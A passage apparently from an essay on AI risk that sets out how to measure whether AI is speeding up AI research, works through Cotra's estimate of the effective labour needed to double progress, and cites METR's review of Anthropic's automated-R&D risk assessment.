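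A definition by effects therefore needs:

- a measure of progress whose units stay comparable as models improve;
- a fixed reference period from before AI contributed much;
- an estimate of how fast progress would be now without AI, allowing for growth in computing power and staff;
- a minimum duration, so that one unusually good model doesn't count as a faster pace;
- access to unreleased models and internal records for someone outside the company.

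Meeting these conditions would show how much AI changed the pace, but not how skilled the AI was. Cotra's calculation illustrates the difference. She treats overall capability as the product of training compute and better methods. If compute normally provides between a third and a half of the growth and continues at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double:

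(2 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 2.5 and (2 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 3

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for the improvement in methods, which would require 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, she settles on roughly 10 times. Anthropic staff have informally reported about 12 times.

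Her answer depends strongly on the assumption about experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, methods improve 2.5 times as fast with 6 times as much labour. If labour has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same speedup takes 21 times as much labour, and with a weight of 0.7 it takes less than 4 times as much. Progress could therefore double with either agents that greatly outperform experts or many cheap agents that mostly save experts time.

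A change in pace also takes months to confirm, and by then the models responsible are already in use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 had been low. It also found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", nearly four months before the review was published.
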